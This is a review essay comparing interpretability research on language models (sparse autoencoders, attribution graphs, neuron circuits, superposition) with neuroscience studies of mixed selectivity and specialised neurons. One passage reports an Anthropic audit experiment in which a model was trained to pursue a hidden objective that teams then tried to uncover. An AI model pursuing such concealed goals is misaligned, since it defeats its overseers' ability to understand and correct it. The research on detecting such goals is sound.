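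This is probably compatible with the Arabic script feature turning up even in a separately trained model. Bricken's group had reported matches for a few conspicuous kinds of text, such as Arabic, Hebrew and DNA sequences. Features like these probably recur because a model can't reach low loss without them, while the many narrow features can divide up what remains in different ways.

Another test is whether the method also produces convincing features where there should be none. Bricken's group ran one version of this test by shuffling the weights of its one-layer model and training an SAE on the shuffled model. The SAE found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

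Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights as well as on trained ones. They had a language model describe the features, then scored how well each description predicted the feature's activity. The scores were worryingly similar for both kinds of model. A random network has learned nothing, but it can pass on patterns already in the text.

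The two experiments may have had different results because they measured interpretability differently. A feature for a single word is trivial, but it is easy to describe and predict, so it can get a high automated score. Bricken's researchers looked at what the features were about, although they knew which network was random. Heap's result therefore shows that a good average score is not evidence that trained models contain features of their own, but it does not show that they contain none.

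Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to the SAE instead of the model. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE is meant to learn good directions, so an evaluation whose scores barely depend on whether it has done so cannot show that the directions are right. The interventions in Claude 3 Sonnet are better evidence, but researchers have to compare their effects with those of intervening on other directions.

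### Comparison with simpler methods

Some researchers tested whether the features are useful, leaving aside whether they are real. The natural comparison is with a linear probe, a linear readout trained on labelled examples to detect one property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where good features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Probes using SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

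AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested detection and steering in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A simple method was among the best for detecting a concept. It subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it and uses the difference as a direction. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

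These comparisons favour the simpler methods in one respect, because a probe or a difference of averages needs labelled examples of the concept, whereas an SAE finds its directions without them. This difference matters little to someone who already has labels. AxBench results also depend on how researchers choose a feature for each concept. In a 2025 reply, Dana Arad and colleagues argued that the inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effect on the output, and that SAEs steer much better when researchers choose features by that effect.

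### Circles and curves

An SAE treats each feature as a direction with a strength, but some features don't fit this description. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week, and the months of the year, as points in order around a circle. Moving the activation vector around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

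No single direction captures the day, just as none captured the angle of the line in the three-neuron example. An SAE covers a circle with several features, each active over one stretch, much as tuned neurons cover the range of angles. Engels's group found the circles by looking for sets of SAE features that belong together. In 2025 Anthropic researchers described a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks the length of a line of text along a curve that many features share.

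Such results count against the claim that each feature is one direction, but they don't refute the broader idea that populations of artificial neurons carry features. They also mean that someone who reads SAE features one at a time can miss the structure, just as someone who reads neurons one at a time can.

### DeepMind's decision and the replies

Google DeepMind had worked extensively on SAEs, and in 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of them for its Gemma 2 models. In March 2025 its interpretability team announced that it would lower the priority of fundamental SAE research, as part of a wider change of aims among practitioners.

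The team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse, and probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also lost accuracy, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unfamiliar behaviour, but doubted that improving them was the best use of its time.

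Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the negative results and argued about their scope. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng and colleagues pointed out that the failures involve concepts that researchers could name in advance. SAEs do better at finding unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it.

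An experiment at Anthropic, also in 2025, gave this some practical support. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, and SAE features were among the tools they used. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or its training data. SAEs were not necessary, though, since searching the training data also exposed the objective.

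The other main defence came from attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer lead to features in later layers and finally to an output. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to build them in 2025. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the layer's activations.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then features that favour the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Such interventions provide evidence about how a model reaches an answer, which probes and benchmark scores do not. The researchers said their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

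### A partial return to neurons

Researchers had favoured learned features because they believed neurons were poor units for tracing how a model works. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at an unfair disadvantage, at a time when neuroscientists were also reconsidering specialised cells.

They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", the model should prefer *are* to *is*. The test used four sentence patterns, and the harder ones placed a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, the group used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 new pairs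 to test it. The sentences in each pair differed in whether the noun was singular or plural.

The researchers scored a circuit in two ways. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average activity. Suppose the preference for *are* is 5 points in the intact model and 1 point when every unit is fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. Completeness measures how much of the preference survives when only the circuit's units are fixed. If that leaves 1.2 points, the score is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

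Arora's group first changed which numbers they counted as neurons. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B expands its input into 14,336 activities, applies a nonlinear function, and then compresses the result into 4,096 outputs. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the 4,096 outputs as the neurons. But each output is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activities, so it mixes the neurons together, much as the rotation did in Bau's experiment. When the group used the activities before compression, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. This fits the older argument that neuron axes are special only where the network applies a function to each neuron separately.

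The second change was to the method for finding important neurons. Testing each neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate its effect by multiplying its activity by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. This estimate can be wrong when the function is curved. For example, Llama's activation function turns an input of 2 into 1.76, but the slope there is 1.09, so the estimate is 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several intermediate points, but it is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models.

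Arora's group used RelP, which replaces the curved parts of the calculation with straight lines fitted to each input. In the example, it treats the function as multiplication by 0.88, which gives exactly 1.76. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP assigns half the product to each. For 2 and 3, whose product is 6, it assigns 3 to each, whereas the usual estimate assigns 6 to each, 12 in total. The researchers used the simplified calculation only to choose neurons and tested the chosen circuit in the original model.

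With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, had nearly perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons. The circuits were as sparse as those made from SAE features, had no reconstruction error and needed no extra training. The researchers also got smaller circuits when they withheld the paired sentences. The comparison used one public set of SAEs for Llama, with further checks on two Gemma models, so better SAEs might again outperform neurons.

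Arora's team then repeated the Dallas question on the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey's team had found with transcoders, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

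### What the neuron result covers

Subject-verb agreement is a favourable test for small circuits. The model only has to track whether the subject is plural, the sentences follow a few fixed patterns, and the researchers tested the circuit on the same patterns they used to find it. The questions about capitals are also nearly uniform. Results on these two tasks do not show that a few hundred neurons would account for how a model holds a conversation or does a long calculation.

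A small circuit can also consist of neurons that are hard to interpret. One neuron in the group that favours "Austin" had the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston. These neurons matter for the answer, but it would be misleading to label them individually as "Austin" or "Dallas" neurons. Bricken's annotator had judged whether a unit has one meaning, while Arora's group measured how few units a task needs. Features can therefore be easier to interpret than neurons even when a task needs about as few neurons as features.

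The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for subject-verb agreement, the group needed about 100,000 connections to reach over 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledged that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and proposed grouping neurons and improving the automatic descriptions.

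Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested neuron circuits in five models on a more varied set of six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions, with 1,000 examples of each. They defined each example's circuit as the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest estimated importance. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of each circuit. For whole components, such as MLP layers, the figure was about 80 to 90 per cent.

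Removing the few shared neurons still hurt a task more than removing the same number of random neurons, and far more than removing another task's neurons. But a list of neurons from one set of examples describes the task only partly, and it depends on the method used to find them. Neuron circuits found with RelP and with a version of integrated gradients had only 16 per cent of their combined neurons in common.

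Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits of learned features have the same problems, so replacing neurons with features would not obviously solve them. Arora's group asked only that anyone who proposes a new way of learning features compare it with the MLP neurons. Ameisen's team had compared its transcoders with neurons chosen by how active they were, but not with neurons chosen by their effect on the output, so nobody yet knows how much the transcoders added.

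## Specialised neurons reconsidered, 2019 to 2026

Neuroscientists also went back to single cells after turning to populations. Recordings by Rigotti's and Raposo's groups had suggested that neurons far from the sensory areas mix variables without forming types. In 2019 another group reported distinct types in the rat's frontal cortex, and researchers have argued about this ever since. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed session on the question at a 2023 conference, where the intensity of the discussion surprised Lorenzo Posani, one of the organisers.

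### One variable for each cell type

*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), by Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and three colleagues, examined the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps animals judge what a choice is worth. Rats did a task that combined a perceptual judgement with reward-based choices. The researchers grouped the neurons by their responses, without specifying in advance which variables to look for. Each group matched one variable, such as the rat's confidence in its decision, in a simple model of how the rats chose.

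They also examined cells that send their output to the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in choosing actions. Over time, these cells kept signalling a single variable, the overall value of the choice. This is stronger evidence than the grouping alone, because the researchers selected the cells by their connections, not their responses.

As with the "praise" cell, the label depends on which variables the experimenter lists. A confidence cell might fire most after a correct easy decision and least after an incorrect easy decision, so an experimenter who listed difficulty and correctness would call it a nonlinear mixture of the two.

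A 2021 study in *eLife* by David Hocker, Christine Constantinople and two colleagues gave partial support. They found five clusters of neurons in the lateral part of the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, and one resembled the cells that project to the striatum in Hirokawa's study. Just before the rat chose, only this cluster carried information about earlier rewards. But cells in all five clusters responded to the rat's choice and to receiving a reward, so the clusters did not each represent a single variable.

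### Types and mixing are separate questions

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), who included researchers from both the rat and the monkey work, tried to clarify the terms in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. They distinguished how many variables a cell responds to from whether the cells form groups.

We can plot each cell as a point showing how much two yes-or-no variables, A and B, each add to its firing rate. A cell that fires 10 more spikes per second for A and 5 more for B is at (10, 5).

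| Population | Cells | Do cells mix variables? | Do cells form types? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure | Half at (10, 0), half at (0, 10) | No | Yes |
| Mixed, categorical | Half at (10, 5), half at (5, 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed, category-free | Scattered, such as (10, 5), (2, 9), (7, −3) | Yes | No |

A linear readout can recover A from any of these populations. In the second one, twice the rate of a (10, 5) cell minus the rate of a (5, 10) cell changes by 15 when A is present and does not depend on B. The arrangement does matter for wiring, because in the pure population a downstream cell that needs only A can connect to just one group.

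It is hard to tell whether real neurons form types. Raposo's group had compared the angles between neighbouring neurons with those expected from a random scatter. But if most neurons respond strongly to A and weakly to B, their responses form a long, thin cloud of points, in which the angles between neighbours are smaller than in a round cloud. A test that compares the data with a round cloud would then detect types that don't exist.

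Hirokawa's group used a version of the test, called ePAIRS, that allows for this by comparing the data with a random cloud stretched in the same way. A positive result shows that the cells are not spread as a single smooth cloud would be, but not that they fall into sharply separate groups.

### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

Much of the disagreement could have come from comparing different animals, brain regions and tasks. In a November 2024 preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues therefore applied the same test to many regions, using the International Brain Laboratory's recordings from mice doing a single task.

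In this task, a visual pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. In some blocks of trials the pattern appears on the left 80 per cent of the time, and in others it appears on the right 80 per cent of the time. Posani's group analysed 13,733 cortical neurons from 153 sessions.

The researchers fitted a model for each neuron that predicted its activity from eight variables: the type of block, the pattern's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This represented each neuron as a point with eight coordinates. The model explained 16 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity on average, and the researchers left out neurons whose activity it barely predicted.

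They tested for types as follows:

1. A standard program, k-means, divides the points into clusters.
2. A number called the silhouette score rates the division. If a neuron is on average 2 units from the members of its own cluster and 5 units from the nearest other cluster, its score is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. A score near zero means that the neuron lies between clusters.
3. The researchers draw random points from a single smooth cloud with the same centre, the same stretching and the same number of neurons.
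4. They cluster and score the random points in the same way, many times over.
5. The region counts as having types only if its score is well above the scores of the random clouds.

The random clouds are important because k-means divides any set of points into clusters. In the anterior cingulate area, a prefrontal region, the sorted neurons seemed to form clear groups, one of them driven by whisker movements, but the random clouds gave equally good scores.

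Only three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the forelimb area of the primary somatosensory cortex. The evidence for types weakened from sensory to prefrontal regions, with a correlation of −0.63 between a region's score and its position in the cortical hierarchy.

The test required at least 50 usable neurons per region, and only about 20 of the study's 43 regions had that many. Other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex did not pass the test, so neuron types are not a general property even of primary sensory regions.

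In the mouse's primary visual cortex, the clusters depended on block type, whisker movements, contrast and choice. The region therefore has types that mix variables, as in the second row of the table. These types are not Hubel and Wiesel's orientation cells, because the eight variables did not include the angle of a line.

When Posani's group pooled neurons from the regions that had failed the test, those from the touch and movement regions formed clusters, but those from the prefrontal regions did not. Neurons pooled from the whole cortex also formed clusters. A neuron's responses therefore give some information about where in the cortex it lies, even though its immediate neighbours may respond quite differently.

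### Clusters limit dimensionality

If neurons form k tight clusters, all the cells in a cluster respond the same way, so the population's activity can span at most k dimensions. Posani's group worked out what happens when the clusters are looser.

They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which depends on how evenly the activity varies along its different axes:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

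Four axes with a variance of 5 each give 20²/100, or 4. If the variances are 17, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same, but the ratio falls to about 1.4, because one axis accounts for nearly all the variation. For randomly placed clusters, the highest ratio a population can reach is:

maximum = M × k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

The maximum dimensionality depends on the number of conditions (M), the number of clusters (k) and how much the cells within a cluster differ from one another (σ). With 16 conditions and three clusters with no internal variation (σ = 0), it is 2.4. If σ is 1, it rises to 6.6. Diversity within clusters therefore adds dimensions even if the number of clusters stays the same.

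The mouse data followed this pattern. With 16 conditions (four yes-or-no variables in every combination), regions with more clustering had lower participation ratios, and the ratio rose towards the prefrontal end of the hierarchy. The formula predicted the actual ratios fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72.

Regions also differed in how many conditions they distinguished. A region that represents only the side of the pattern, for example, has two distinct activity states rather than 16. The researchers merged any conditions that a linear readout could not tell apart, which left 5 to 16 per region, with more in regions higher up the hierarchy.

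They then measured the shattering dimensionality, which is how many ways a linear readout could split these remaining conditions into two groups. In almost every region, the readout could perform at least 90 per cent of the splits they tried. By comparison, pure and adding cells alone would allow perfect separation for only 52 of the 6,435 ways to split 16 conditions into two equal groups.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted a split as successful if the readout was right at least 65 per cent of the time. A readout that put 11 of 16 conditions on the correct side would pass, at about 69 per cent. The result is therefore better evidence that regions resemble one another than that each region can reliably support nearly any decision.

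### The published version and its limits

*Nature* published the work on 15 July 2026, according to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*, which reports more than 14,000 neurons from about 180 sessions. Sources word the published title slightly differently, but it replaces "always high-dimensional" with "highly separable". The new wording fits the data better, because the participation ratio varied considerably between regions, while the share of possible splits hardly did.

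In the Columbia University Zuckerman Institute press release *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, senior team member Stefano Fusi says of specialised neurons that "they are the exceptions. They're not the rule." The clustering analysis does not quite establish this, since it tests whether cells form groups, not how many variables each cell responds to. A scattered population can still include some cells that respond to only one variable.

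It is also unclear whether the brain benefits from all this diversity. RISC's *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), the summary of a talk on the work, concludes that cortical circuits "prioritize diversity over categorical structure". But the preprint notes that networks with random connections already produce high-dimensional activity, so the diversity might arise without any special arrangement. Anne Churchland, who helped to collect the recordings, similarly told The Transmitter that a brain is easier to build if its connections don't need precise targets.

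Posani's group considered the task the study's main limitation. All the mice did the same fairly simple task, many after more training than they needed. Artificial networks need clusters for complex tasks but not for simple ones, so a richer set of tasks might reveal types that this one did not. The measured dimensionality also depends on what the animal does. According to an essay in The Transmitter, activity in the motor cortex appears to have more dimensions when researchers record a wide range of movements than when animals only reach from point to point.

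Other recordings conflict with the mouse results. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) described each neuron by its responses to four trial types in four periods of the task. Using the ePAIRS test, it found that selectivity was not randomly mixed across cells in the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex. Posani's test found no types of neuron in regions of this kind. The two studies used different tasks, and ePAIRS tests for unusually close neighbours, whereas the silhouette score measures how well separated groups are.

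The rise in dimensionality towards the prefrontal cortex may not hold for monkeys either. In *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, Brincat, Siegel and colleagues (2018) recorded from six cortical areas while monkeys sorted images into categories. Activity reflected the categories more strongly and had lower dimensionality in areas closer to the prefrontal cortex. The task might explain the difference, since sorting many images into a few categories favours a code that discards detail.

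### Learning reduces the dimensions

Training is another reason why laboratories might get different answers. If a population starts out mixed and becomes specialised with practice, the result depends on when the experimenter records.

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, tested this by recording from two macaques, starting with their first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a blue or green colour and then a square or a diamond. A reward followed blue with square and green with diamond, but not the other two pairs. As in the example of the mouse and the fruit, the outcome depended on the combination. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the screen. They showed they had learned the rule by looking away more often on trials that would not bring a reward.

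Early in training, a linear readout could recover colour, shape and their combination from the prefrontal activity, and the cells' selectivity looked randomly mixed. By the last quarter of training, colour and shape had become harder to read out, but their combination had not. The width of the shapes, which had nothing to do with the reward, also became harder to read out. The average readout accuracy across all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into equal groups fell.

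In a second experiment, the researchers introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule. The population came to represent the new and familiar conditions along a shared axis, so a readout could apply the rule regardless of the stimuli.

Many of the late-stage cells responded mainly to whether the combination would bring a reward, so they might look like specialists. Wójcik's group showed mathematically that a population with only such cells performs the task well with the least total firing. Artificial networks trained to do the task with limited activity reached the same solution. Limiting total firing could therefore produce specialised cells, even if the brain has no general rule of assigning one cell to each variable.

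The recordings covered only 376 neurons. The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so they compared different cells early and late in training and could not track changes in any one cell. The monkeys might also have paid less attention to irrelevant features once the stimuli became familiar.

The two groups measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the near-maximal separability in well-trained mice. Suppose that after training a population distinguishes only rewarded from unrewarded combinations. Wójcik's measure averages the readout's accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions in half. The readout is perfect for one split, puts six of the eight conditions on the correct side for 16 others, and is at chance for the remaining 18, so the average is about 63 per cent. Posani's method would first merge the conditions that the population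 doesn't distinguish, leaving two conditions and one possible split. The readout separates those two conditions perfectly, so the same population would score 100 per cent.

Learning can also add structure to neural activity in people. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Hristos Courellis and colleagues recorded from neurosurgical patients during a reasoning task. Once the patients had learned to draw the right inference, cells in the hippocampus represented several variables in the abstract form that Bernardi's group had described in monkeys. The results were similar whether the patients had learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions.

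### Face cells that change their code

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that a neuron's tuning can reverse within a single response, whereas most of the work so far assumes that it stays the same while the stimulus is present. They recorded from three macaques' face patches, small regions of the inferotemporal cortex rich in cells like those Gross had reported. The monkeys looked at 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds.

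The researchers wanted to know whether face cells use a code specific to faces or a general code for all objects. They used the image classifier AlexNet to describe each picture by 60 numbers. For each cell, they found the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which its firing rate rose most, once using only the faces and once using only the other objects. If face cells use the general code, the two directions should match.

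Averaged over the whole response, the cells' preferred directions for faces and for objects did not match. For objects, nearly all the directions pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, so objects that looked more like faces excited the cells more. For faces, the directions varied widely. Artificial AlexNet units, which have only one direction by construction, gave similar directions for both sets of pictures, so the method did not cause the mismatch.

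When the researchers divided the response into 20-millisecond windows, the directions for faces and objects matched for roughly the first 50 milliseconds of the response. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the direction for faces reversed within the space's two main dimensions, while the direction for objects stayed the same. The reversal took less than 20 milliseconds across the population. In the first face patch, 62 per cent of cells clearly reversed, and in the second, 57 per cent did so a little later.

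Averaging a cell's firing rate over time can hide this switch in tuning. Suppose a cell first fires at 25 spikes per second for an unusual face and 35 for a typical one, then after the switch fires at 15 for the unusual face and 5 for the typical one. Averaged over two windows of equal length, its rate is 20 for both faces, so a tuning curve based on the average would be flat.

After the switch, the cells also began to respond to finer features of faces, and fewer of them were strongly active. The later activity made it easier to reconstruct the face the monkey had seen. The group concluded that the cells first detect a face and then help to tell it from other faces. This partly supports both sides of the argument about specialisation. The same cell uses a general code at first and a face-specific code afterwards, so a label such as "face detector" is accurate for only part of its response.

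The monkeys were looking passively, so the recordings do not show whether they used the later code to recognise anyone. Because the second patch switched later than the first, the researchers think that connections within the first patch cause its switch, rather than signals returning from the second.

### A map from firing patterns

Researchers can also look for specialisation in how neurons fire spontaneously, rather than in what they respond to. In *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) recorded 24,248 units in awake mice, about half of them in the prefrontal cortex. They described each unit by its firing rate, how irregularly it spiked, and whether the length of one gap between spikes predicted the length of the next.

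The researchers sorted the units that were probably excitatory into eight categories. About 57 per cent of units stayed in the same category from one part of the session to the next, compared with 18 per cent expected by chance. Slow, regular firing was typical of much of the prefrontal cortex and of regions high in the cortical hierarchy generally.

In the mouse prefrontal cortex, firing patterns and tuning to the animal's choice in a task were related to each area's place in the network of connections. The maps of activity did not follow the borders of the subregions that anatomists define by how the tissue looks under a microscope. A study that averages neurons within an anatomical subregion may therefore combine cells with different roles, and whether a test finds distinct types of neuron may depend on where the researchers draw the borders.

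Units with high firing rates were more likely than others to be tuned to choice, although the group had expected choice-tuned neurons to have the slow, regular firing typical of the prefrontal cortex. An experimenter who sought out active cells would therefore overestimate how common choice tuning is in the area.

The program placed units on a map where firing properties change gradually, and the researchers then divided the map into eight categories. These categories are convenient for comparing regions but are not eight cell types, whereas Hirokawa's clusters were meant to identify natural groups.

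### Words and categories in people

Since the work on concept cells, recordings from patients undergoing brain surgery have provided new evidence about highly selective neurons. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), Mohsen Jamali, Ziv Williams and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex while people listened to sentences and stories. Some cells responded selectively to words with related meanings. They responded to meaning rather than sound, so a cell could distinguish *sun* from *son*, and their response to a word depended on the sentence it appeared in.

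These cells seem less specific to single words than the term "word neuron" suggests. Each responded to a broad area of meaning, and the researchers combined many cells to predict the category of the word a person was hearing. This is closer to Barlow's cardinal cells than to grandmother cells, although Barlow's account requires each cell to have a fixed message, which is harder to assign when responses depend on context.

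Brain scans show some specialisation at a much coarser scale. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026) mapped responses in areas known to prefer faces, bodies or scenes. Within each area, most of the properties it examined had their own patch of tissue. In an area that prefers bodies, different patches responded to different body parts. Each block of tissue a scanner measures contains a very large number of neurons, so the cells within a patch could still be mixed, much as the neurons Posani studied clustered across the cortex but rarely within a region. Posani's group and Ueli Rutishauser's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology are now investigating whether single neurons in people follow the same pattern as those in mice.

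## How closely the two shifts match

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both found units that respond to several things, and both turned from single units to patterns across many. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates polysemanticity with what neuroscientists usually call "mixed selectivity". The two terms describe much the same kind of unit, but the two fields built different theories on such units, and in one respect the theories are opposite.

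### More dimensions than variables, or fewer

With nonlinear mixed selectivity, a population's activity has more dimensions than it needs to represent its variables. For example, the conjunction cell adds a third dimension to the activity that represents the mouse's two variables. In superposition, by contrast, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as when h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features in one number.

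Rigotti's group analyzed recordings from 237 neurons for a task with three variables, whereas Bricken's group fitted 4,096 features to a layer of 512 neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as having far fewer active features per input than neurons in the layer, and far fewer neurons than total features. Rigotti's recordings fit the first condition but reverse the second, because they have far more neurons than task variables.

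| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is mixed | A few task variables, each with a value on every trial | Many features, most of them absent from any one input |
| Who chooses the variables | The experimenter, by designing the task | Usually an algorithm, such as a sparse autoencoder; people label the features afterwards |
| Claimed benefit | A linear readout can split the conditions in more ways | A layer of fixed width can represent more features |
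| Cost | What a readout learns in one situation transfers less well to others | Features interfere with one another when they are active together |
| Test | Measure the dimensionality, or the share of splits a linear readout can make | Count the features that one decoder can recover, and compare the count with the number of dimensions |

A population can have either property without the other. The toy model's pentagon represents five features in two dimensions. If exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1, a readout along a feature's own direction gives 1 when that feature is active and at most 0.31 when another is, so a threshold of 0.5 detects each of the five. But a linear readout can make only 10 of the 15 possible divisions of these five conditions into two groups. It can separate two neighbouring features from the other three, but not two that are further apart. The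 mouse's three cells allow all seven ways of dividing the four conditions into two groups, but their directions don't overlap, because A, B and their combination each have a cell of their own.

The two could also occur together. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations, so a brain area that needed to represent many of them might run short of neurons and use overlapping directions. A task with three variables could not reveal this.

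The drawbacks differ too. Shi and colleagues show that when d feature directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, must total at least d(d − m)/m. For the pentagon this is 7.5, or 1.5 per feature. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 9 per feature. If every feature were always active, with a value of +1 or −1 at random, the interference in a simple linear reading would typically be about 3, enough to hide a true value of 1. If each feature were active 1 per cent of the time, it would be about 0.3. Superposition therefore depends on most features being inactive at any given time.

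Task variables are never absent in this sense, because each has some value on every trial. In 2015 Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma studied how well a decoder can recover two stimuli when each neuron averages its responses to both. According to Shi and colleagues, halving the strength of the neurons' responses in Orhan and Ma's simulations reduced accuracy less than this mixing did, and so did doubling the variability of their spike counts. This is compatible with Rigotti's result, because recovering two stimuli separately is a different task from classifying their combinations. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that need only some function of the stimuli, such as the mouse's judgement of whether two smells match.

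### What one neuron can show

A single neuron that responds to several things is weak evidence for either theory. In the rotation example, which has no superposition, the first neuron's activity matches the superposed code h = f₁ − f₂ up to scale. An experimenter who recorded only that neuron could not tell whether the layer had squeezed two features into one dimension or a second neuron held the rest of the information.

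*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) lists three reasons why a feature might be spread over several neurons: rotation, superposition and composition, in which a network builds one feature out of others. It also describes superposition without any spreading. For example, 100 neurons could represent 200 features if each neuron responded to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A neuron's activation would then be ambiguous unless something else in the layer indicated whether the text was code or fiction, so even in this case a later layer could not rely on one neuron alone.

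Nonlinear mixing is easier than superposition to detect in a single neuron, because the experimenter only has to check whether the separate effects of A and B add up. An artificial neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) counts as nonlinearly mixed by this test, because it is equivalent to the conjunction cell. But the same neuron could belong to a layer with or without superposition. To tell which, a researcher has to know how many dimensions the whole layer has and how many features it represents.

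Elhage and colleagues therefore relied on broader patterns to argue that real models contain superposition. For example, polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, while in language models the neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. Superposition could explain both patterns if the features in those layers are especially sparse, but nobody had measured their sparsity directly.

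### Differences in access

Counting dimensions is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks. He begins by saying that he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is. Barrett, Morcos and Macke gave a similar list from a standpoint between the two fields in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018).

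| | Brains | Artificial networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units recorded | A small sample, with noise | All of them, for as many inputs as the researcher likes |
| Connections | Mostly unknown; a wiring map may not show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits | Every weight is known exactly |
| Interventions | Possible with electrodes, drugs or light, but hard to confine to one neuron | Exact, for any unit or weight |
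| Repetition | Every animal has different neurons, which change over time | Anyone with a copy can test the same unchanged neuron |
| Learning history | Largely unknown | Every training input and the learning rule are known |

Image classifiers are also easier to study because they use the same weights at every position in an image, so one description covers thousands of copies of a neuron. Olah estimated that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones. His group could therefore examine each one.

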